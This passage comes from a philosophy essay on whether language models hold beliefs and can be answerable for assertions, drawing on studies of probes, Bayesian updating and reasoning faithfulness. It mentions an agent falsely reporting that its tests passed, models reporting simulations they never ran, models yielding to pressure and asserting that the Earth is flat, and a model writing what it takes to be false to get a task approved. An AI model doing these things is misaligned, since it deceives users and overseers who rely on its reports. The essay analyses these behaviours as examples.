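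Butlin and Viebahn think that even well-trained models fail a second condition on assertion. They argue that assertion is a social practice with norms, so an asserter must be open to sanction by those it deals with. Sambrotta (2023), in *If God Looked Into AIs, Would He Be Able To See There*, develops a similar thought from the decision by the journal *Nature* and bodies that advise journals to rule out ChatGPT as an author. They held that it can't take responsibility, but allowed that it might contribute to research. Sambrotta thinks this position is unstable, because taking responsibility is part of using language. On Sambrotta's account, people learn to follow rules through praise and blame, but machines can't appreciate these *as* reward or punishment because nothing we do to them hurts or pleases them.

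But the sanction in Brandom's scorekeeping need not hurt. Tom sanctions Nadia just by ceasing to rely on her, whether or not she minds. A liar may not care that nobody trusts him, but he has still lied, and lying requires making an assertion.

One could answer that the liar has something to lose, such as loans or work, even if he feels nothing about losing it. This seems a better explanation of why sanctions matter than suffering, but it also makes it easier for a machine to qualify as answerable. Suppose several AI agents are building software together. One reports that its tests have passed when they haven't, and the others begin to ignore its reports. It can't finish its part without the others, so it starts to attach the full test results to each report, and after a while they rely on it again. Losing their trust hindered its work, and it acted to regain that trust. One would want to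 see the same in a vervet monkey before agreeing that vervets keep score.

Sambrotta could deny that the agent minds, and he may well be right. But if answerability requires minding, then it depends on sentience, and the objection no longer rests on anything peculiar to the space of reasons. Anyone defending the objection would have to explain why a creature must be able to suffer to owe a reason.

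Apology is a harder case for models than assertion. *Beyond bullshit* argues that chatbots can produce only rote apologies, because they lack the capacities that a real apology requires. When the chatbot writes that it is sorry for misleading Maya about the notice, she would ordinarily take this to mean that it will be more careful, but it can't be more careful tomorrow if it remembers nothing. A three-year-old whose mother makes him say sorry also apologises by rote, but he can do better next time, and so could an agent with a log. Whether that would be an apology if the agent felt no regret is a separate question, and people also disagree about it when politicians apologise.

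### Who has to answer?

On the idea of "proxy assertion", a chatbot speaks on behalf of some person or firm. This works fairly well for refunds. When a shop's chatbot promises a refund that the shop doesn't give, the customer complains to the shop, as if the shop itself had made the promise. But nobody at the company that built Maya's chatbot has any view about the bridge near her house, and nobody there meant to tell her anything. Sambrotta makes this objection to proxy assertion.

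Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, thinks the objection leaves a responsibility gap. A speech act creates commitments towards a particular person, so if the chatbot told Maya that the bridge was closed, someone owes *her* a justification. No human fits that role, and the chatbot seems to be the best candidate. Löhr concludes that we must either accept that chatbots only seem to speak or broaden our notion of responsibility to include them.

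The company would have to pay if Maya suffered a loss, but that doesn't settle whether the chatbot is answerable for what it said. A dog's owner has to pay when the dog bites the postman, and that doesn't make the dog answerable for the bite. But someone other than the payer can be answerable too. If an employee gives a customer false information, her firm may have to pay a great deal of money, and the customer can still ask her why she said it.

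In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) argues that improving models could not by itself make them answerable. He says that in exchanges between people and models, only people enforce standards of correctness, only people are accountable, and an output counts for something only if people take it up. On his account, undertaking a commitment means occupying a position in a practice where others can challenge and sanction you, and you bear the consequences if they withdraw your entitlements. Because the criterion requires a position rather than an ability, no "behavioral evidence can satisfy" it, which Fenoglio says is by design. He leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems such a position.

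Fenoglio is right that we couldn't tell whether a network is answerable by studying it in isolation, just as we couldn't tell that a woman is a judge by examining her brain. But people who can confer a position can also refuse it. Slave-owning societies often barred enslaved people from testifying against free ones. Those people still made claims and had reasons for them. Fenoglio could say that they held one another answerable, which is surely true. Yet we also think the courts *wronged* them by refusing to listen, and that makes sense only if something about them, apart from any position the courts gave them, entitled them to a hearing. We can ask whether a model also has whatever entitled them to one.

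There are practical reasons to give models' outputs a public standing before settling whether models can be answerable for them. In *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, Jülich (2026) imagines a citizen asking a reliable chatbot whether a cabinet secretary engaged in serious corruption. Jülich argues that a chatbot should give a flat yes or no to such high-stakes questions only with a certificate of entitlement, which auditors could check and citizens could contest. Someone could then challenge the grounds for an answer, much as Tom challenged Nadia, and perhaps get it withdrawn, whether or not the chatbot has a mind.

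But suppose that a law goes beyond this and makes certain agents answerable in their own right from the first of January. They have funds to pay compensation from, and they lose their licences if they make too many unsupported claims. Their networks do not change when the law takes effect. On Fenoglio's criterion, the law might well put an agent in a position to make commitments. It would be very strange if the law also gave the agent its first belief about a bridge. Brandom can accept that result, because a new law can also put someone in debt overnight. Anyone who finds it incredible has a reason to think that being answerable for a claim is different from believing it.

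## What experiments show about language models and evidence

Researchers can study how a network responds to new evidence without deciding whether anyone owes anyone a reason, and a new law wouldn't change that response. Some experiments look for a reasonably stable state, which must exist for a belief to be correct or incorrect. Others test whether a model's answers change as the evidence changes. A few bear on whether models recognise evidence as a reason, as the grasp requirement demands.

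None of these experiments included GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, which were among the strongest public models at the end of 2026. Researchers who study the inside of a network also need a model whose weights have been released, and those models are usually smaller. Larger and newer models have mostly done better on these tests, so the best current models may not share the failures of older ones.

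### A state that could be true or false

Economists often find out what people believe by offering them bets. Someone who would rather have a dollar if it rains than a dollar if it snows presumably thinks rain is more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubted that this would work for language models, which can't spend a dollar and may not want one. But researchers can read and alter every number inside a network, so Herrmann and Levinstein proposed looking there for a representation of truth. They count a representation as belief-like to the degree that it meets four criteria:

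- Accuracy: it mostly marks true claims as true and false claims as false.
- Coherence: the claims it marks as true fit together, so it doesn't mark both a claim and its negation.
- Uniformity: it works in the same way for different subjects, such as geography and chemistry.
- Use: the model draws on it in working out what to write.

None of these criteria involves new evidence. A program that answered questions by looking up facts in a well-kept table might meet all four, even if nothing its users typed could change the table. If a model meets the criteria, it plausibly has states that can be true or false, but it may not be able to revise those states.

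Researchers usually look for such a representation with a probe, a small separate program trained to classify sentences as true or false from a network's internal activity. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, used probes to test all four criteria, both on a network's overall activity and on single attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Large models did well on accuracy. To test use, they pushed the activity along the direction the probe associated with truth, and this reliably changed what the models did. Probes trained on varied material found a direction that worked across subjects, as uniformity requires. Coherence was only moderate. They think the results support attributing beliefs to models on some standard accounts, which identify a belief by the role it plays.

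Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, tested in more detail whether models use the information they have to correct their own answers. They worked mainly with three models with seven or eight billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. They asked questions such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City", to which a model might answer "Hillary Clinton". They kept only the wrong answers that the model contradicted in a separate conversation, for example when asked where Clinton was born. Then they let the model continue writing after its wrong answer to see whether it would take the answer back. The highest rate was 26 per cent, and one model's rate on one set of questions was below 2 per cent.

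A probe trained on unrelated trivia helped explain this. Its reading just after an answer predicted poorly whether the answer was right, but predicted much better whether the model would take it back. When Yang and Jia shifted the models' internal activity towards "incorrect", the models took back more than 70 per cent of their answers, compared with almost none when the shift went the other way.

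The state that the probe detects therefore has some of the same effects as doubt in a person. But it conflicts with what the same network writes about Clinton's birthplace in another conversation. Such a conflict doesn't rule out belief, because people sometimes blurt out a name they would have rejected if they had thought first. However, it makes it hard to say which of the two answers the model believes.

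Models also contradict themselves more between conversations than within one. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked three models how likely various future events were, and looked for sets of answers that would let a bookmaker win whatever happened. Suppose someone puts the chance of rain at 60 per cent and the chance of no rain at 50 per cent. A bookmaker could sell them a bet on rain for 60 cents and a bet on no rain for 50 cents, with the winning bet paying $1. They would pay $1.10 and get back $1 whether or not it rained.

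When Filbry and colleagues asked the questions in separate conversations, usually more than half of the sets of answers had a fault of this kind. When they asked the questions in a single conversation, the share fell to 10 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in thirty for Gemma 4 31B. This fits Goldstein and Levinstein's suggestion that each conversation may have its own agent. But a forecaster who couldn't remember her earlier forecasts would also contradict them, and we would still think of her as one person.

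### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, returned to bets, which Herrmann and Levinstein had set aside two years earlier. They tested nine models on three kinds of problem: whether a patient should have a test for chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two groups in a social science experiment will have the higher average result. They used 500 cases of each kind and asked 16 questions about every case. In some questions they asked how likely something was, and in others they asked for a decision, such as whether to accept a bet.

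An invented example shows what they were looking for. Suppose a model acts as if there is a 25 per cent chance that Ana is the werewolf, and it is offered bets that win *r* points if she is and lose one point if she isn't. Such a bet is worth taking if the chance is above 1/(*r* + 1). The model should therefore refuse a bet that wins two points, which needs a chance above about 33 per cent, and accept one that wins four, which needs a chance above 20 per cent. If it has been told to vote against anyone with a more than 20 per cent chance of being the werewolf, it should vote against Ana. An observer who saw only its responses to the two bets could work out that its degree of belief is between 20 and 33 per cent, and so predict the vote.

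Real answers are less tidy. Smolin and Wilder inferred a number *z* between 0 and 1 for each case, and assumed that it affects the probability *p* of a "yes" to any given question like this:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* + *β* ln(*z*/(1 − *z*))

Each question has its own *α*, which sets how readily the model answers yes, and its own *β*, which sets how sharply the answer depends on the degree of belief, *z*. Because *β* must be positive, a higher *z* always makes a "yes" more likely.

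They then used *z* to predict answers they hadn't used to infer it. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order between 80 and 95 per cent of the time. Predictions for the weaker models were much worse. Adding a second hidden number didn't noticeably help. In the best models, the answer to a direct question asking for a probability was over 90 per cent as useful for prediction as all the other answers together. Presenting a decision as a bet rather than a threshold also made little difference in the strongest models, whereas weaker ones often bet only at a higher probability.

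If having beliefs means being predictable in terms of them, as Dennett thinks, this is strong evidence that the best models have beliefs. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. The sceptic could point out that a simple formula that turns a patient's age and blood pressure into a risk score, then compares the score with a threshold, would pass this test perfectly. But we can predict what the formula will do just by reading it, so attributing beliefs to it doesn't help us predict it, as Lederman and Mahowald said of the thermostat. We can't do the same for a model that has to judge from a transcript which of several players is lying.

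### How closely the answers follow the evidence

Filbry and colleagues gave models a problem that has an ideal answer, like the chimpanzees' problem but with eight invented classes of protein instead of two boxes. Each model learned how likely each class was at the start and how likely each laboratory result was for each class. It then received up to six results, one at a time.

Without written reasoning, all five models soon went wrong, and the probability they gave to the right class ended up more than 30 percentage points below an ideal reasoner's. Three of the models could also reason in writing before they answered, and when they did, their probabilities were almost exactly right. In a harder version, where nobody could work out the exact answer on paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly until Filbry and colleagues let it write and run code, after which it did as well as the ideal reasoner.

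These models can evidently calculate what the evidence supports, but a student can do the same in an exam without believing anything about the proteins. A second test comes closer to measuring the models' own opinions. Each model asked yes-or-no questions to identify an animal. Filbry and colleagues compared the model's overall view of which animals were likely with its separate judgments about how well each animal fitted each answer. The models were again inconsistent without reasoning, though Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten answers when it reasoned.

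A model can depart from the ideal Bayesian calculation and still respond to evidence. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) measured how far models' updates were from exact ones when the models took in evidence by different methods. With some methods the updates were nearly exact, while with others the models seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often led to better results on the task, from which Chen and colleagues infer that the models' assumptions about the world were wrong. If a rattle is weak evidence of food, someone who thinks it is very strong evidence will do better by changing their belief cautiously than by calculating exactly from that false assumption.

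Gupta, Corona and colleagues, in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, traced most of the models' errors to their initial estimates. Those estimates of a coin's bias were wrong before any flips, but the models then revised them broadly as they should. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger models follow Bayes' rule, the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, more closely. It found a strong correlation (*r* = 0.906) between how closely a model's updates follow the rule and the logarithm of its number of parameters. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that the fit gets worse as a game goes on, and that in the early rounds the updates inside the network are better than those in the model's answers.

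Language models respond to evidence within a conversation, and the better ones often do so very well. The plover that learns a particular walker is harmless does far less with its evidence, though it can keep what it has learned.

### Giving way without any evidence

A good believer should also keep its beliefs when nobody has given it a reason to change them. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tried to talk models out of five well-established claims without offering evidence against them: that the Earth is round, that people have landed on the Moon, that evolution is true, that Madrid is the capital of Spain and that 2 + 2 = 4. They used social pressure, such as an appeal to friendship, and sceptical arguments that the model couldn't really know anything because it had learned everything from data. They also used the model's own concessions against it.

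The first eight models tested had been released by October 2025 and included GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Social pressure alone made all eight give way, typically within three to eight turns. The eight successors tested next were available in February 2026 and included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. Some of these resisted social pressure, even when the user threatened to end the conversation, but they eventually gave way in response to sceptical arguments and criticism of how they were arguing.

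Sokol and colleagues recorded a failure if a model gave way in any of five runs, so their results don't show how often models give way. They don't conclude that models lack core beliefs, meaning commitments that many other beliefs depend on. They didn't test people in the same conversations, so they don't conclude that people would do better. They excluded openly hypothetical answers, but a model could have been playing along without indicating it. They suggest using probes to check whether the internal representation of a claim changes when the model gives way.

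They also count a model as giving way if it only suspends judgment, which is less clearly a mistake. A sceptical argument about a model's training, if it is any good, is an undermining defeater, like the news that the kitchen clock has stopped. A model that accepted that all its sources were unreliable, and so stopped saying that the Earth is round, would be drawing a reasonable conclusion from a bad premise. Some of the models, including GPT-4o, went further and asserted that the Earth is flat. That is much worse, because having an unreliable source for a claim isn't a reason to think the claim false.

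Giving way to a friend is harder to interpret, since social pressure may only mask the capacity to respond to evidence, as Flores allows. A man who agrees with a bully may still believe the truth, and we can find out by watching what he does after the bully leaves. We learn less if a model defends the round Earth again in its next conversation, because that conversation starts without any trace of the old one.

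### Losing a reason and keeping the answer

Suppose your watch and the kitchen clock show the same time, and you then learn that the clock has stopped. You lose one reason for your belief about the time, but you should keep the belief because your watch still supports it. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested ten open models on problems with this structure.

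In the simplest kind of question, the rule is to choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody has it, the one with the highest score. For example, A scores 7, B scores 9 and C scores 5, and B has priority. The models always answered such questions correctly. Park and colleagues then withdrew the statement that B had priority. B is still the right choice because it has the highest score, but the models were right in only 46.7 per cent of cases like this. They were right in 93.1 per cent of cases where another candidate had the highest score and the correct answer therefore changed.

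The other tasks were bAbI, which involves tracking a changing situation, and two sets of logic problems, FOLIO and ProofWriter. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers, with and without brief written reasoning after the withdrawal.

| Task | Before withdrawal | Answer should stay: no reasoning | Answer should stay: reasoning | Answer should change: no reasoning | Answer should change: reasoning |
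|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 100.0 | 46.7 | 74.5 | 93.1 | 91.8 |
| bAbI | 76.1 | 64.5 | 79.8 | 56.4 | 80.1 |
| FOLIO | 63.1 | 30.9 | 53.5 | 81.3 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 28.6 | 41.2 | 42.3 | 58.4 |

Reasoning helped considerably when the models should have kept the same answer. When five of the models answered without reasoning, telling them to review the remaining evidence added only about three percentage points on average. Training them on a task helped much more with that task, but less reliably with the other tasks.

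The written reasoning shows that the models sometimes went wrong by leaving out a candidate altogether after it had lost priority and picking the better of the other two. A chimpanzee that took the stone to show that box A was empty would be making a similar mistake. On the logic problems, the models reported less need to look at the evidence again when the answer should have stayed the same, although they found those cases harder. The apes in O'Madagain's study did better, since they looked again when two views conflicted.

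However, a user told the models to disregard a statement, so they didn't discover for themselves that a source was unreliable. To match the ape experiment more closely, researchers could give an agent readings from two thermometers and let it come across a repair log showing that one had been faulty all week. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) suggests that models might find conflicting or coincidental evidence difficult because most of the text they learn from presents well-justified information and correct explanations. This explanation is speculative. The largest model Park and colleagues tested had only 32 billion parameters, so stronger models might do well.

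### Raining, but not believed to be

The philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." The sentence may well be true, since it can rain without your knowing. You could also say the same thing about somebody else, or about what you believed yesterday, without absurdity. The usual explanation is that when you assert something you present yourself as believing it, and the second half of the sentence denies that you do.

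Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, asked 12 models whether it made sense for someone to say things like "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." Eleven were small or medium-sized open models, and the other was Claude Haiku 5.5. Overall, the models ranked such sentences between ordinary sentences and contradictions, as people do. Rewording the sentences didn't make them more acceptable to the models, so the models weren't just reacting to a familiar string of words.

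The researchers then put the same words in a different situation. Robin's teacher asks her to read out the sentence on her worksheet and add a comment. She reads "The side gate is closed" and adds "but I don't believe that." This makes sense, because Robin isn't vouching for what is on the worksheet. When the models reasoned in writing first, they were 53 percentage points more likely to accept the sentence here than when Robin asserted it. When they didn't, they were 40 points more likely.

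Two controls tested whether the classroom setting simply made the models more likely to accept sentences in general. Acceptance of an ordinary sentence rose by only 6 points with reasoning and 15 without. In the other control, Robin says "It's my turn, but I don't believe that" without reading any of it from the worksheet. Acceptance fell by 4 points with reasoning and rose by 10 without. Most models were evidently responding to whether Robin was asserting or reading.

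This looks like a grasp of what assertion involves, but the next test gives some reason for doubt. Zheng and colleagues described Robin's situation and asked what she was likely to say. Separately, they gave the models Robin's statement and asked what situation she might be in. For example, Robin might have good evidence that a glass walkway is safe but be unable to believe it. Given this situation, seven of the models indicated that she would say the walkway isn't safe, and that she wouldn't say "It is safe, but I don't believe it is." Yet when given that last sentence, the same models inferred that the speaker had good evidence the walkway was safe but couldn't believe it.

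Written reasoning made such mismatches more common. When models reasoned in writing and their own answers ruled out Robin saying Moore's sentence in a situation, they still accepted that situation as an explanation of the sentence 27 to 58 per cent of the time, depending on the model family. Without written reasoning, they did so 2 to 34 per cent of the time.

The models' written reasoning suggests that they were recalling a rule. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89 per cent of theirs. When the sentence appeared without context, 70 per cent of the reasoning across all the models cited a rule about such sentences as grounds for rejecting it. None of it derived what Robin could assert from her evidence and beliefs. In the walkway case, where Zheng and colleagues think the sentence is acceptable, Claude Haiku cited the rule every time and based its answer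 on it about half the time.

People might fail this test too. Zheng and colleagues compared the models' answers in the two directions with each other and with an ideal listener, but not with people's answers. Moore's sentence is also about asserting, so it only indirectly tests whether a model recognises evidence as a reason for believing. Many people who weigh evidence well would struggle to explain what is wrong with the sentence. Zheng and colleagues also allow that larger commercial models may do better.

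### Whether the stated reasons did the work

A model's written reasoning shows how it reached an answer only if the reasoning led to the answer. Zheng and colleagues don't assume that it did, and treat the reasoning as more behaviour to study. One reason for caution is a 2023 study in which Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A for new questions too, and justified their choices without mentioning the pattern. People in the choice blindness experiments also gave reasons that couldn't have produced their choices.

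Filbry and colleagues found a more blatant case. In the hardest version of the protein problem, models with no way to run code sometimes reported the results of a simulation they had not run. If an accountant did this, we would say she had made up her grounds, even if her figures were right.

But the reasoning a model writes does affect its answer, even if other things do too. Smolin and Wilder had two models write five separate pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each one. About half the variation in the probabilities depended on which piece of reasoning the model was continuing from.

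A stated reason can also be genuine but incomplete. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava argue in a 2026 paper that a model's reasoning can be faithful even when it doesn't mention a hint the model received. Likewise, the wet street may lead Nadia to think that it has rained, even if a gloomy mood made her readier to think so. This would be enough to make the wet street one of her reasons. Boghossian's taking condition also requires that she draw the conclusion *because* she takes the wet street to support it. We can't tell whether a model meets this condition just from the fact that its reasoning affects its answer.

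### What the models have read

Models have learned from an enormous amount of text, some of it philosophy, in which people explain why one thing is evidence for another. So when Maya's chatbot explains why a year-old notice is weak evidence, how much does that support the idea that it recognises reasons?

A model's explanation can be evidence that it recognises reasons. But if the model would produce a good explanation 95 times in 100 whether or not it recognises reasons, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the explanation doesn't change the odds that it does. Chimpanzees are easier to test in this respect, because they can't have learned their responses from written discussions of examples such as the stopped clock.

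Learning about reasons from other people isn't a defect in itself, and McDowell stresses that children do it too. A student who first hears of Moore's paradox in a lecture can come to understand it, and we would test whether she has by giving her a case the lecturer didn't discuss. The invented proteins and the worksheet are such cases, and many of the models handled them well. Asking about Robin from both directions is another, but most of the models gave inconsistent answers.

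A failure like that can be more informative than a success. When a model names the paradox, states the rule correctly and then misjudges the walkway, what it has read about the paradox hasn't helped it with this case. This doesn't show that the model never recognises a reason, just as the same mistake wouldn't show that about a student.

The agent with two thermometers would be a better test, especially if nobody pointed it to the repair log. It might find the log, stop relying on the faulty thermometer, keep the conclusions that the other one supported, and trust the first again once someone had repaired it. A critic could still object that the agent had only worked out what caused the numbers on a display, just as the chimpanzee may only have worked out that the stone made the noise. The agent, unlike the chimpanzee, could reply that it had asked itself whether the readings were good evidence,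 but a model that had never asked itself this might well write the same thing.

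## Whether there is one kind of belief, and what depends on it

Even if everyone agreed about what the agent with the two thermometers can do, and about how a chimpanzee works out that a stone made the rattle, some people would say that both have beliefs and others would deny it. They might then be arguing only about a word. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra took this view of whether computers can think, which he said was no more interesting than whether a submarine can swim. The philosopher Henry Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, adds that English speakers say aeroplanes fly but don't say submarines swim, and that this difference doesn't matter in fluid mechanics. He largely accepts Dijkstra's point but thinks ordinary words still matter. Someone who asks whether their AI companion understands them won't be satisfied with a report on how engineers trained it.

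We can test whether a dispute is about a word by doing without the word and seeing what disagreement remains. Without the word "belief", McDowell and a defender of animal belief have little left to argue about. He grants that the dog is aware of the oak and wrong about the cat, and she can grant that the dog can't ask itself whether it has good reasons. Davidson and Brandom would still disagree with her about what the dog's states are like. Davidson would deny that the dog can be wrong from its own point of view, and Brandom would deny that its states are about the cat unless people interpret them that way.

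People may also be using the word "belief" for two different things. Curry (2021), in *How Beliefs are like Colors*, distinguishes the beliefs that people attribute to each other in everyday life from the mental states that some cognitive scientists posit. He argues that either can occur without the other, much as the colours we see may not correspond to the physical properties of surfaces. If so, the neighbour at the window and a neuroscientist could give different answers about the dog without contradicting each other.

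### More and less like a belief

Starzak and Newen reject the demand for a yes or a no. They think a creature's states are more or less like beliefs, depending on how far they meet three criteria:

- The states carry information that is separate from any particular motive, and the creature can combine them with one another and with different motives.
- The states have some structure, typically with parts that stand for such things as objects and properties.
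- The creature notices new information, groups it with what it already has about the same thing, and adjusts its states when the evidence changes.

Brandom's parrot only squawks "That's red", but Alex, a real grey parrot trained by Irene Pepperberg, did much better on the second criterion. He could represent a single object as red, as round and as wooden. Rats meet all three criteria to some degree. In an eight-arm maze, they can learn that finding ordinary food in one arm in the morning means there will be chocolate in another at midday. Starzak and Newen count this as a simple belief because the rats can recombine what they know about foods, places and times when the arrangement changes. A five-year-old who learned the same rule would connect it with far more of their other knowledge than the rats do.

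The same animal can use what it knows flexibly on one subject and rigidly on another. Vervet monkeys have a fixed escape response to each kind of predator, but they use what they know about one another's relationships in many ways. Starzak and Newen also think we adjust our belief reports to the kind of creature we are describing. Saying that a three-year-old believes Uncle Bob is coming tomorrow explains why she starts painting him a picture, even though she couldn't define "uncle".

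Shevlin suggests something similar for language models. He calls a mental concept "deep" if it depends on how a mind does something, and "shallow" if it depends mainly on what the mind does. Mental imagery is fairly deep. Some people who report having no mental images are still good at working out how an object would look if rotated, and we say they do this without imagery, not that they have an unusual kind of imagery. Shevlin thinks belief is shallower, because we often attribute beliefs based on a stable pattern of behaviour.

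Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that belief by its nature makes believers uncomfortable when they meet contrary evidence, and Shevlin doubts that AI models would meet that condition. But he points out that biologists study vision in both humans and insects, even though the light-detecting cells in their eyes work differently. Whether models have beliefs may likewise depend on whether we are trying to understand human belief or something that humans share with other intelligent systems.

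He then proposes that states can be like beliefs along several dimensions, such as how well they respond to evidence, how freely they combine with other states in reasoning, and how much emotion they carry. He takes the idea from philosopher Andy Egan, who thinks some delusions are halfway between believing and imagining. In Capgras delusion, patients insist that an impostor has replaced a close relative, but they don't work out who did it or why. Schwitzgebel's *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* also allows for cases where it isn't quite right to say that a person believes something.

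Shevlin uses the dimensions to distinguish people from language models, and both from chess computers, whose "beliefs" concern a single game. The table adds animals and children, based on the experiments with them. It also adds a column for how long new information lasts, because Shevlin notes that a language model loses most of what it picks up in a chat when the chat ends.

| | Response to evidence | Use in reasoning | Emotion | New information lasts |
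|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Good in simple cases | Limited, but more than one use | Probably | Yes |
| Chimpanzee | Weighs clues and drops one that something else explains | Good with physical problems | Probably | Yes |
| Two-year-old | Good in simple cases, poor at learning whom to trust | Like a chimpanzee with physical problems, better with social ones | Yes | Yes |
| Language model | Often excellent within a conversation, but may yield to mere pressure | Covers almost every subject, with contradictions between conversations | No good evidence | Usually not, unless it has stored notes |

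These placings are rough and don't add up to a ranking. The model can reason about far more than the dog can, but the dog will remember tomorrow where it found the biscuit. Which of the four is most fully a believer depends on how much weight we give each column, and that depends on why we want to know.

### Leaving the question open

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that the models people talk to have "quasi-beliefs". A system quasi-believes something if we can suitably interpret its behaviour as that of a system that believes it. Maya's chatbot, for example, quasi-believes that the bridge is closed if treating it as believing this is a good way to make sense of what it writes. Interpretivists such as Dennett give roughly the same account of belief itself. But Chalmers is only defining a new term, so someone who thinks that models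 have no beliefs can still agree that they have quasi-beliefs. Saying that models have *only* quasi-beliefs would misuse the term, since Chalmers introduced it to leave open whether they also have beliefs.

Congdon (2025) complains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that this leaves out what we most want to know. Chalmers himself says that quasi-beliefs are easy to have, and that even a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, has them if it carries a map of the flat. Congdon adds that ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could be said to have a quasi-desire to know more about whoever was typing. He thinks language models differ from ELIZA in more than degree, and that we will eventually have to decide whether they have quasi-beliefs or real ones. He also objects that a user can reverse a model's quasi-beliefs just by telling it to act as a villain.

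The last objection is weaker than it looks, because an actor who plays a villain doesn't give up her own opinions. We would need to know whether any of a model's quasi-beliefs stay the same while it plays a role. If a model playing a villain says that the bridge is open but plans Maya's route around it, the model still has the quasi-belief that the bridge is closed. Even a Roomba can have quasi-beliefs, but that is a problem only if someone draws conclusions from them that require more than a Roomba has.

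### Moved by evidence or answerable to it

A follower of Brandom or McDowell can object that these proposals all measure how well a creature responds to evidence, but not whether it is *answerable* to that evidence. On this view, a creature could improve in every column of the table and still never be one that ought to have known better. Nadia is answerable in this way. When Tom mentions the street cleaners, she loses her right to claim that it has rained, even if she still feels sure that it has. The graded scale hides this difference because it treats her as different from a chimpanzee only in degree.

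Being answerable for one's beliefs may be a further status that some believers have and others lack. A girl might think at three, and again at thirteen, that there is no milk in the fridge. When she is thirteen, her father can fairly complain that she didn't look behind the juice. He wouldn't have held her responsible in this way when she was three, but that doesn't suggest that she had no beliefs then.

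Korsgaard (2004), in *Fellow Creatures*, divides belief in roughly this way, holding that animals can form beliefs instinctively or rationally and counting learned responses as instinctive. For example, a puppy that has met a beehive now sees beehives as things to avoid. She thinks even this involves taking one thing to count in favour of another, though only a person is aware of doing so and can question it. A stung animal may come to avoid anything that looks like a bee, whereas a person can wonder whether all striped insects sting, and investigate. Korsgaard therefore draws the line about where McDowell does, but she thinks there are beliefs on both sides of it.

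Boyle would call these two species of belief, and on that view the puppy still has beliefs. Brandom can object more strongly, because he thinks states get their content from the practice of holding one another answerable. On his view, a creature outside that practice has no contentful states to which a further status could be added. The idea of a further status therefore depends on the assumption that such creatures can already represent things, so it can't be used to prove that they do.

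The standards people apply when they attribute beliefs also seem to vary. Curry (2020), in *Interpretivism and norms*, draws on evidence that many different norms govern this practice. He concludes that anyone who explains belief by how we interpret each other must either give up the idea that norms are part of what belief is or accept that the relevant norms differ between contexts. Neither option easily supports the claim that every believer must grasp the standard we apply to a witness in court.

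### Prediction and blame

To predict where the dog will run next, we only need to know that it has a state that changes with the evidence and guides what it does. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) thinks that knowing about similar states is crucial for making AI systems safe. If engineers find that the concepts of killing and of humans are active inside a system, they still don't know whether it represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". And if it represents a war, they need to know whether it takes the war to have happened or has the war as a goal. Chalmers wants tools that log such states.

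For this purpose, he is willing to extend the ordinary concepts of belief and desire to cover even a thermostat, which represents the room as being at 60 degrees and aims at 70. One can keep such a log without first showing that the system grasps reasons. But the log will be of little use if the states it records change with every rewording of a question, so even this weak notion of belief requires some stability.

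Knowing whether a creature grasps reasons can still improve some predictions. If you tell Nadia that the person who gave her directions to the station was guessing, she will probably ask someone else. A dog would usually stop following someone's pointing only after that person had misled it.

Blame seems to require more than belief in the weak sense. Korsgaard observes that people sometimes blame animals for cruelty or praise them for affection, but that no one would blame an animal for being thoughtless. It is fair to call someone careless about the evidence only if they could have asked whether it was good enough. Suppose the chatbot can't do that, and Maya drives an hour out of her way because it wrote that the bridge was closed. She should direct her complaint at the people who built or deployed it. *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Consciousness* quotes and disputes a passage in which the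 writer Ted Chiang warns that mistaking fluent text for consciousness or moral agency could lead us to assign responsibility to "entirely the wrong parties". Saying that the chatbot believed, in the weak sense, that the bridge was closed carries no such risk, because it doesn't excuse anyone.

It is less clear which notion of belief deceit requires. To lie is roughly to say what you believe to be false in order to mislead someone, and the weak notion of belief may be enough to make that description useful. If a probe shows that a model marks a sentence as false, and the model writes it anyway because it helps to get a task approved, engineers have something to fix, whether or not anyone can blame the model. Shevlin thinks that words like "deceit" and "manipulation" can apply to models when the words pick out patterns that are stable across contexts. The law often works this way, without settling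 questions about free will. But Shevlin allows that such patterns may not justify the richer trust we place in moral agents.

### Who has claims on us

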